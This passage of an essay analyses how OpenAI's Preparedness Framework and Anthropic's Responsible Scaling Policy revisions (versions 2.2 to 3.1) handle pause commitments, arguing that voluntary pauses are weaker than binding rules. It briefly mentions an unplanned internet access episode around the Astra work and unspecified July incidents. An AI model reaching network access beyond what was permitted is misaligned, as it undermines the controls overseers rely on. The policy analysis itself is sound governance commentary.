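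The framework called for a halt until safeguards good enough for the Critical level were specified, but some work on Astra continued under the new controls while the rest waited. Whether OpenAI met that condition depends on its own judgement that the new controls were good enough. The unplanned internet access in September shows that keeping a constraint in the text does not guarantee that people enforce it.

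Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable, regardless of what its competitors did. In Version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic presents its strongest safety standards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that it cannot commit to following them alone.

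Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither applies if Anthropic has a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards and a careless competitor has a similar one. The old text required Anthropic to stop in that case. The new text allows it to continue, though its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision.

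By this test, Anthropic relaxed the constraint without having learned that the models were less dangerous. It argued that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. This could be right, but it is a claim about competitors, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. The rewrite also added Risk Reports and, in some cases, outside review, which make a bad decision easier to see but do not forbid it.

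Later in 2026, Anthropic took stricter measures than its new text required. It paused training after the July incidents and delayed its next model, and Version 3.1 states that the company remains free to take such measures. However, a company can abandon a voluntary pause more easily than a rule, especially when competitors are close behind.

The company may yet turn some of this practice into policy. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates, which the policy does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic says only that it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot reach it. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals the company has completed or substantially changed. The October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development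 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
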